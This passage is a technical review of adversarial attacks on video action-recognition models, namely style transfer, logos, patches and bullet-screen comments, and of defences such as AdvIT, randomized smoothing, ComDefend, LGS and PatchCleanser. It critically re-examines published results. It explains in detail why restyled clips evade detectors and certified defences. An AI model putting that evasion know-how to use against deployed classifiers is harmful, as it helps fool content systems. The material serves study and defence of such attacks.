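A fixed logo is consistent from frame to frame because its shape and position don't change, like a television station's logo. It may still score worse when the camera moves. Flow estimated from the original clip would shift the logo with the scenery, so a logo that stays put would count as an error. Flow estimated from the altered clip could correctly show it as motionless. The published definition doesn't specify which clip to use. Tang and colleagues concede that viewers may notice a static logo more in a moving scene.

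Bullet-screen comments move steadily at one pixel per frame. A good flow estimate can predict this motion, and the mask can exclude the background that reappears behind each comment. Partly transparent comments are harder because the letters and the scene behind them both move at the same pixel, but optical flow assigns each pixel only one movement.

STDE's patches occupy only some frames, so they can appear and vanish within a fraction of a second, and the movement inside them is unrelated to the scene around them. Neither logo paper gives an inconsistency score for STDE, but an example shows how such patches would affect it. Suppose the camera and scene are still, the mask removes nothing, and a patch covers 10 per cent of the frame and differs by 100 steps from what it hides. Each comparison between a frame with the patch and one without it then adds 10 to the sum, which is divided by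 15 to give the score.

| Frames with the patch | Times it appears or vanishes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 to 16 | 1 | 10.7 |

Scattering three patches nearly doubles the score compared with putting them in a row, which matches what a viewer would see. The last row of the table doesn't match, because a patch that appears once and stays causes a single jump but gets the worst score. It scores worst because all 15 later frames differ from the first. Two attacks with the same score can therefore look quite different when the clip plays.

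### What viewers thought of the movement

The teams that used the inconsistency score did not apply it to StyleFool or LocalStyleFool, so their results don't show whether patches or style changes are smoother. The user study in the LocalStyleFool paper compared the two by asking 97 participants to rate the consistency of ten clips of each kind from 1 to 5.

| Clips | Average consistency | Below clean clips by |
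|---|---|---|
| STDE | 1.91 | 2.01 |
| StyleFool | 3.24 | 0.68 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.65 | 0.27 |
| Clean | 3.92 | |

STDE scored much further below the clean clips here than in the naturalness test, where the gap was 1.28. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the patches being conspicuous and appearing in only some frames. That is plausible, but their question covered both how smoothly values change between neighbouring pixels and how smoothly one frame leads to the next. Sharp patch edges would lower the score even if the patch never flickered.

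The same ambiguity affects LocalStyleFool's lead over StyleFool. Both attacks use the temporal loss when restyling. LocalStyleFool also tracks its regions through the clip, which may steady the colours. But it leaves part of the frame in its original style, which could be enough to make a clip look smoother. The study also used a different set of ten clips for each of the four conditions, so differences in the footage could explain some of the 0.41-point gap.

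### Detecting an attack from inconsistent predictions

A defender can use optical flow too. AdvIT, a detector from 2019, warps earlier frames to construct a pseudo frame, a prediction of the current frame. It gives both frames to the classifier and compares the outputs. In a clean clip, the two frames look almost the same, so the outputs should agree. In an attacked clip, the noise in one frame usually doesn't match the noise in the next, and warping disturbs it further, so the classifier may no longer give the pseudo frame the wrong label.

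In Cao and colleagues' tests, AdvIT examined five frames per clip. It compared each with pseudo frames built from the previous three frames and averaged the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where P(y) is the score for label y on the real frame and Q(y) the score on the pseudo frame. The divergence is zero when the scores are identical. The next table uses invented scores for a haircut clip, a model with only two labels, and natural logarithms.

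| Clip | Real frame: haircut, archery | Pseudo frame: haircut, archery | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Altered with noise | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Restyled | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.004 |

AdvIT measures whether the classifier's predictions for a real frame and a pseudo frame agree. The noisy clip stands out clearly, but the restyled clip doesn't, although its label is just as wrong. The restyled clip's new colours belong to the objects and move with them, so the warp carries the colours into the pseudo frame, and the classifier gives both frames the same wrong label.

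Cao and colleagues ran AdvIT on 50 attacked clips from each dataset and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked clip as more inconsistent than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool's search without styling | 99% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
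| V-BAD | 97% | 94% | 96% | 93% |
| H-Opt | 93% | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| StyleFool | 58% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

AdvIT detected the first three attacks, which are restricted, very well, but it did little better than guessing against StyleFool. With 50 attacked and 50 clean clips, an AUC near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so even the 58 per cent on UCF-101 could be due to chance.

### Why did AdvIT miss the stylised clips?

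Cao and colleagues credit the temporal loss for the clips going undetected by AdvIT, and add that fewer queries in the last stage leave less noise that is inconsistent between frames. They did not run AdvIT on clips restyled without the temporal loss, so the loss may matter less than they suggest. A tint that flickered slightly might still produce the same wrong label in every frame and so also go undetected.

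The amount of noise may not explain the result either. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, StyleFool's pixel search changed the stylised clip about as much as the restricted version changed the original, with a PSNR of 29.4 decibels against 27.7. The paper doesn't say whether AdvIT was tested on clips from targeted or untargeted attacks. If they were targeted, AdvIT missed StyleFool despite a similar amount of noise. If they were untargeted, many contained no search noise, because restyling alone had already changed the label.

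These results conflict with Cao and colleagues' claim in the LogoStyleFool paper that defenders can detect style changes to all pixels "with ease". They cite the original papers on AdvIT and ComDefend and report no test of their own. Both papers date from 2019, before StyleFool existed, and ComDefend repairs clips instead of detecting attacks. The claim holds for the whole-frame noise in the table, but the only direct test of AdvIT on whole-frame style changes found the opposite. That test covers only AdvIT, so a newer detector might do better.

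In the LocalStyleFool paper, Cao and colleagues argue that AdvIT would detect their attack even less well than it detects StyleFool, because viewers rated their attack as more consistent. They did not test this, and AdvIT's score on StyleFool was already only 52 to 58 per cent, so it could hardly have dropped further.

AdvIT might be more useful against some patches. When an STDE patch appears in a frame, a pseudo frame built from earlier frames without the patch should get a different prediction, much as in the noisy example. A fixed logo would probably go undetected, since it also appears in the pseudo frame. Neither logo paper includes a test with AdvIT, and the LocalStyleFool experiments did not include one on STDE.

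## Which defences work against patches, and which against style changes?

A defence works only if the attacker's change has some property that the defender can rely on. The change may be numerically small, it may consist of fine noise, or it may leave most of the frame untouched. A small patch has the last of these properties, but a whole-frame style change has none of them. (AdvIT relies on yet another property, inconsistency between frames.)

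### Defences against small changes

Adversarial training, which uses attacked clips with their correct labels, aims to find parameters θ that minimise

E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with the maximum taken over all changes δ in a set Δ,

where L is the classifier's error and E is the average over training clips. Δ is usually a small norm ball, because a gradient calculation can quickly find a nearly worst-case change inside one. Cao and colleagues argue that a defender can't do the same for StyleFool, since every new style image produces a different change. In the LocalStyleFool paper, they add that the defender doesn't know which regions the attacker will restyle. They tested neither claim. The argument is also weaker for patches, because a defender can easily describe the possible changes as any colours inside any rectangle up to a given size.

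Randomized smoothing replaces a single classification with a vote. A program adds strong random noise to many copies of the clip, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that label, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

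Cao and colleagues extended this method from images to video, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows how often the smoothed classifier gave the correct label.

| Clips | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 63% | 54% | 56% |
| StyleFool's search without styling | 52% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| V-BAD | 51% | 49% | 45% | 45% |
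| H-Opt | 44% | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| StyleFool | 13% | 7% | 9% | 7% |

Smoothing kept much of the accuracy under the three restricted attacks but very little under StyleFool. It also lowered I3D's accuracy on unaltered UCF-101 clips from 87.6 per cent to 54 per cent.

The robustness certificate never covered changes as large as StyleFool's, although the paper concludes that StyleFool breaks it. With 10,000 copies and the method's usual confidence level, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.8. Judging by the paper's PSNR figures for C3D, V-BAD changed clips by an ℓ2 distance of roughly 29 and StyleFool by roughly 174. Both are far outside the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't explain why smoothing helped against V-BAD. Smoothing probably helped because its strong noise drowned out the attack's weaker noise.

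### Defences that remove noise

ComDefend is designed to remove fine noise. It compresses a clip with one network, adds random noise to the compressed version and rebuilds the clip with another. Cao and colleagues counted the defence as successful if the rebuilt clip got its original label. With C3D as the victim model, ComDefend succeeded on 36 per cent of StyleFool's UCF-101 clips and 34 per cent of its HMDB-51 clips. With I3D, the figures were 53 and 48 per cent. ComDefend's success rate against the restricted attacks was at least 74 per cent.

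The paper attributes the difference to ComDefend's noise having an average of zero. Such noise hides random grain much better than it hides a tint. Suppose every pixel in a 112 by 112 frame becomes 0.1 redder, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The noise is usually larger than the tint at any one pixel, but averaged over the frame's 12,544 pixels it shrinks to about 0.25/112 = 0.002, while the tint is still 0.1. Random grain of ±0.1 would average out along with the noise.

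ComDefend's partial success against StyleFool may come from removing the noise that the final pixel search adds. Styling alone made C3D mislabel more than half of the UCF-101 clips in untargeted attacks. Removing all the search noise but leaving the style would therefore restore the correct label for somewhat less than half, which fits the observed 36 per cent. ComDefend also had some effect on I3D, where the results were around 50 per cent. Cao and colleagues describe these results as close to a blind guess, but a guess among UCF-101's 101 labels would be right only about 1 per cent of the time.

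Simple filters rely on the same weakness of fine noise. Luo and colleagues tested STAR's altered photographs against JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, median smoothing, blurring and random transformations, and report that 84 to 100 per cent still fooled the classifier. They did not test adversarial training, a certified defence or purification. If STAR's limit on pixel changes applied in these tests, we can infer little from the results about strongly restyled pictures.

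Diffusion purification, a more elaborate way to remove noise, first adds enough noise to hide the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and rebuild a natural-looking picture. *VideoPure* (2025) applies this approach to video recognition. In principle, it suits attacks that leave unnatural fine noise. A believable tint or a readable logo is harder to remove because either could appear in a genuine video, so the rebuilt clip may well keep it. Adding more noise would eventually erase the tint or logo, but also details of the action.

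### Looking for generated images

Cao and colleagues also tried a detector trained to tell real photographs from images made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. It accepted more than 99 per cent of real clips but flagged only 27 to 29 per cent of StyleFool's. The detector had learned to recognise traces of GANs, and StyleFool probably leaves different traces because it adjusts the pixels of a real clip.

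In the test with C3D, the detector flagged StyleFool's clips about a hundred times as often as real UCF-101 clips. But most uploads are genuine. If 100 of a million uploads came from StyleFool, the detector would flag about 28 of them, along with about 2,600 genuine clips at its false-alarm rate of 0.26 per cent, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

A detector of artistic styles would have trouble with StyleFool, because existing detectors recognise a fixed list of styles, such as realism or romanticism, and StyleFool takes its styles from ordinary videos. Cao and colleagues point out that such a detector might assign the original and the altered clip to different styles without showing which was the original. They also suggest having people check whether a clip's label matches the objects in it, but acknowledge that this would be too expensive on a large scale.

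### Smoothing sharp detail

Patches allow a more specific defence than style changes do, because the attacker has to fit a strong signal into a small area, and that area often contains sharp changes in brightness. In 2019, Naseer, Khan and Porikli introduced Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which finds and weakens areas with these sharp changes before classification. "Gradient" here means the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, which the defender can measure without the classifier.

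LGS calculates this change at every pixel and scales the results so that the sharpest edge has g = 1 and a completely flat area has g = 0. It then divides the frame into overlapping blocks and sets g to 0 in every block whose average is below a threshold. This spares isolated edges, such as the outline of a person against a plain wall. Finally, it multiplies each pixel by

1 − λg,

where λ sets the strength of the defence, and replaces negative factors with 0. With λ = 2, for example, a pixel with g = 0.3 in a suspicious block keeps 40 per cent of its value, and one with g = 0.5 turns black.

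Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) relies on the patch having more sharp detail than the scene. Leaves, lettering and crowds are also highly detailed, so LGS can damage genuine content. A patch with smooth colours has strong gradients mainly around its border, so LGS may leave most of it intact.

### Masking the picture twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the picture behind masks and checks whether the label changes, without trying to recognise the patch. It works with any image classifier and can prove that, for certain images, no patch up to an assumed size will change the answer.

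The proof requires a set of masks in which at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. *PatchCURE* (2023) explains the rule with a picture that is a single row of pixels. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a patch of 2 pixels and steps of 2, the masks must be 3 pixels wide. Four such masks are enough for a row of nine pixels.

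In this invented example, the true label is "haircut", and any visible part of the patch makes the classifier answer "archery".

| Mask | Pixels hidden | Label with patch on pixels 5–6 | Label with patch on pixels 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | archery | archery |
| B | 3–5 | archery | archery |
| C | 5–7 | haircut | archery |
| D | 7–9 | archery | archery |

PatchCleanser classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. With the patch on pixels 5 and 6, the labels disagree because only mask C hides the whole patch. PatchCleanser therefore keeps mask C in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the label is "haircut" every time, it returns "haircut", even though most of the single masks gave "archery". If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

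The wider patch in the last column doesn't fit behind any of the masks. All four predictions are "archery", so the program returns the wrong label without a second round. The masks would have to be 4 pixels wide to cover a 3-pixel-wide patch with the same step.

To certify a clean picture, the defender checks that the classifier gives the correct label with every mask and every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch that mask C covers. Applying C makes the attacked picture identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. The defence accepts a minority label only if the label stays the same when every mask is added in turn. A wrong label fails this test because adding C covers the patch and restores the correct label. The defence therefore always returns the correct label, even if the attacker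 knows the classifier and the defence completely.

### What the guarantee costs

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that a classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under any patch attack of the assumed kind. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1 per cent against one square patch, anywhere in the picture, that covers 2 per cent of the pixels.

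LogoStyleFool's logos are larger than that, up to 32 by 32 pixels in a frame of 112 by 112. With steps of 14 pixels, the rule requires masks of 32 + 14 − 1 = 45 pixels in each direction. The defender needs 36 masks to cover every position, and two of them can hide 32 per cent of the frame. Certifying a clip would take 666 classifications, one for each mask and each pair. The classifier would also have to recognise the action in every masked version of the clip, including those where the masks hide the actor's hands.

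These figures assume that the logo stays in one place, so the defender can use the same mask in every frame. If a patch could be in a different place in each of 16 frames, there would be 36¹⁶ combinations of masks, or about 8 × 10²⁴. Bullet-screen comments are also difficult to mask because they spread over the frame, so one compact mask can't hide them all.

Training can make a classifier less sensitive to the masks used by defences such as PatchCleanser. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8 per cent of test images for a ResNet-50 trained normally on traffic signs. The symbol in the middle of a sign determines its meaning, and a mask can hide that symbol. Training with the defence's pairs of masks, placed more often near the centre, raised certified accuracy to 60.0 per cent without changing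 the defence. Accuracy under actual patch attacks was 85.7 per cent, well above the guaranteed minimum. The test used 2,000 images. Similar training might help video classifiers recognise actions that depend on a small object, such as scissors in a haircut.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to classifiers that give one picture several labels by adapting PatchCleanser. It treats patch size and the number of masks as security settings. Larger patches need larger masks, and using more masks takes more computation. *CertMask* (2025) addresses how to choose masks that cover every possible patch, and *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify inputs that may already contain a patch. This research has focused on still images rather than video.

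### Why a style change gets no such guarantee

PatchCleanser's proof requires a single mask that removes everything the attacker changed and leaves enough of the scene to classify. No such mask exists if the attacker has changed every pixel, because it would have to cover the entire frame. The same problem applies to LocalStyleFool, because its final pixel search apparently covers the whole frame.

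Randomized smoothing allows changes to every pixel, but its guarantee covers them only up to a certain total size. This limit, called the certified radius, is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to the clip. StyleFool's change has a size of about 174. Certifying that distance would require a σ of about 54, even if the classifier gave all 10,000 noisy copies the same label. Pixel values run only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so that much noise would hide the clip completely.

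A defender could in principle certify a model against a simpler colour change. If the attacker can only make the whole clip warmer or cooler, for example, a single number describes the change, and the defender can try to prove that the label stays the same throughout the allowed range. Style transfer can't be described so briefly because it can change thousands of local colours and textures in different ways, and a formula covering every change that people would accept would have to capture human judgement.

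### Logos and comments under defence

In the LogoStyleFool paper, Cao and colleagues extended LGS and PatchCleanser to video and tested them against several patch attacks. Fooling rates with these defences in place ranged from 29 to 55 per cent, depending on the attack, model and dataset. Each figure is the average of a targeted and an untargeted rate. The next table gives the results for C3D with UCF-101 clips, and the same average calculated from the paper's undefended results.

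| Attack | No defence | LGS | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-watermark | 24% | 41% | 38% |
| PatchAttack, plain colours | 38.5% | 39% | 29% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 49.5% | 41% | 42% |
| LogoStyleFool, ℓ∞ version | 73% | 40% | 42% |
| LogoStyleFool, ℓ2 version | 78% | 40% | 39% |

The watermark attack appears to succeed more often when the model has a defence. A defence can cause some errors by damaging the picture, but that is unlikely to explain the increase. Without a defence, the attack reached the target label on 2 per cent of clips and produced any wrong label on 46 per cent. If the targeted rate stayed at 2 per cent, the untargeted rate would have to rise to 80 per cent for the two to average 41 per cent.

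The paper's supplement contains a clearer contradiction. Without its final pixel search, LogoStyleFool averaged more than 58 per cent under defence, which is higher than any of the undefended averages for this shorter version (42.5 to 57 per cent).

The most likely explanation is that Cao and colleagues retested only clips that had fooled the undefended model. If so, 41 per cent is the share of successful attacks that still worked against LGS, and the watermark's targeted figure depends on just two clips. Alternatively, they may have counted any wrong label as success under defence, even in a targeted attack. The paper gives no denominator, and its remark that targeted rates for the three older attacks were below 14 per cent doesn't show which explanation is right.

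In either case, subtracting the defended rates from the undefended ones doesn't measure how much the defences helped. If the retested-clips explanation is right, LGS and PatchCleanser each stopped roughly half or more of the successful attacks. Without a defence, LogoStyleFool had many more successes than the watermark attack, so more of its clips would still get through.

Against PatchCleanser, LogoStyleFool's fooling rates were about the same as or higher than those for scattered comments in nearly every test. This is also surprising, because a compact logo should be much easier to mask. The masks may have been too small for the logos, or the classifier may have failed on masked clips. The paper reports neither the mask size nor the certified accuracy.

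The final pixel search seems to make LogoStyleFool easier to defend against, because it adds irregular detail to the logo. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the comparison with other attacks unfair to their method, since those attacks have no such stage and produce smoother patches. But most of LogoStyleFool's targeted attacks fail without the search, so omitting it is practical mainly in untargeted attacks.

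### Shuffling the frames

Tang and colleagues tested SLA against LGS, PatchCleanser and temporal shuffling, which reorders the frames before classification. Shuffling can disrupt an attack that depends on a particular sequence of changes. SLA's fooling rate ranged from 42 to 62.5 per cent across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and defence, and was higher than the other attacks' rates in 14 of them. The table averages each attack's results over two models and three datasets.

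| Attack | LGS | PatchCleanser | Temporal shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, random colours | 29% | 41% | 38% |
| Adv-watermark | 35% | 41% | 58% |
| PatchAttack, plain colours | 43% | 41% | 42% |
| Bullet-screen comments | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| SLA | 50% | 52% | 59% |

These figures have the same problem as those for LogoStyleFool. Against undefended C3D on Kinetics-400, Adv-watermark had a success rate of 2 per cent for targeted attacks and 75 per cent for untargeted ones, an average of 38.5 per cent. Under shuffling, its figure was 60 per cent. For the average to reach 60 per cent, the targeted rate would have had to rise from 2 to 20 per cent even if every untargeted attack had succeeded. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing attacks under one defence than for measuring how much a defence helps.

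Sparse-RS did worst under LGS, although its undefended success in targeted attacks is similar to SLA's. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's rapidly varying random colours, which LGS suppresses. This suggests that a stylised logo withstands at least one kind of defence better than random colours do.

According to the paper, shuffling the frames had little effect on SLA because the logo carries the same pixel changes in every frame. Comments survived shuffling less often than static logos and watermarks did, which is consistent with this explanation, because shuffling breaks up their steady movement across the picture.

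Shuffling frames could also make unaltered videos harder to classify. For example, clips of someone sitting down and standing up contain similar frames in opposite orders, so shuffling could make them hard to tell apart. Neither of the two logo papers reports how LGS, PatchCleanser or shuffling affected accuracy on unaltered clips.

Tang and colleagues also discuss PatchZero, which tries to locate a patch and set its pixels to zero, but they did not test it. The method depends on finding the patch accurately, and the blank area it leaves can itself cause an error.

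### Attackers who adapt

The video papers appear to test defences on clips made by attacking an undefended model. A platform would normally apply its defence to every upload, including an attacker's queries, so the model's outputs would show the attacker whether a clip had got past both the classifier and the defence. The published tests may therefore overstate how well LGS, ComDefend and smoothing would work in practice.

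Some defences would also make it harder to search for a successful attack. PatchCleanser, for example, often returns the same answer after a small change to a patch, so the search gets less information about which changes help. To measure this effect, an experiment would have to run the complete attack against the defended model and report the number of queries as well as the fooling rate. PatchCleanser's certificate doesn't need such a test for attacks within its assumptions, because the proof covers attackers who adapt to the defence. It gives no assurance for patches that are larger or more scattered than it assumes.

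### Training on restyled clips

Style augmentation adds restyled copies of clips to the training data with their original labels. The classifier should then learn that a haircut is still a haircut when the colours and textures change. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on restyled photographs relied more on shape.

This approach could answer part of Cao and colleagues' objection to adversarial training. If training on many styles makes the classifier less sensitive to style in general, the defender doesn't have to predict the exact style image. It might help most against untargeted attacks, where restyling alone often changes the label. It is less likely to stop the pixel search that follows, because that search makes fine changes instead of applying a new style.

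Neither StyleFool nor LocalStyleFool tests a classifier trained in this way. A fair test would use style images not seen in training, measure accuracy on unaltered clips, and let the attacker query the trained model. The training would also need to preserve colour cues that help identify an action. A classifier that learns to ignore blue water, for instance, may recognise swimming less accurately.
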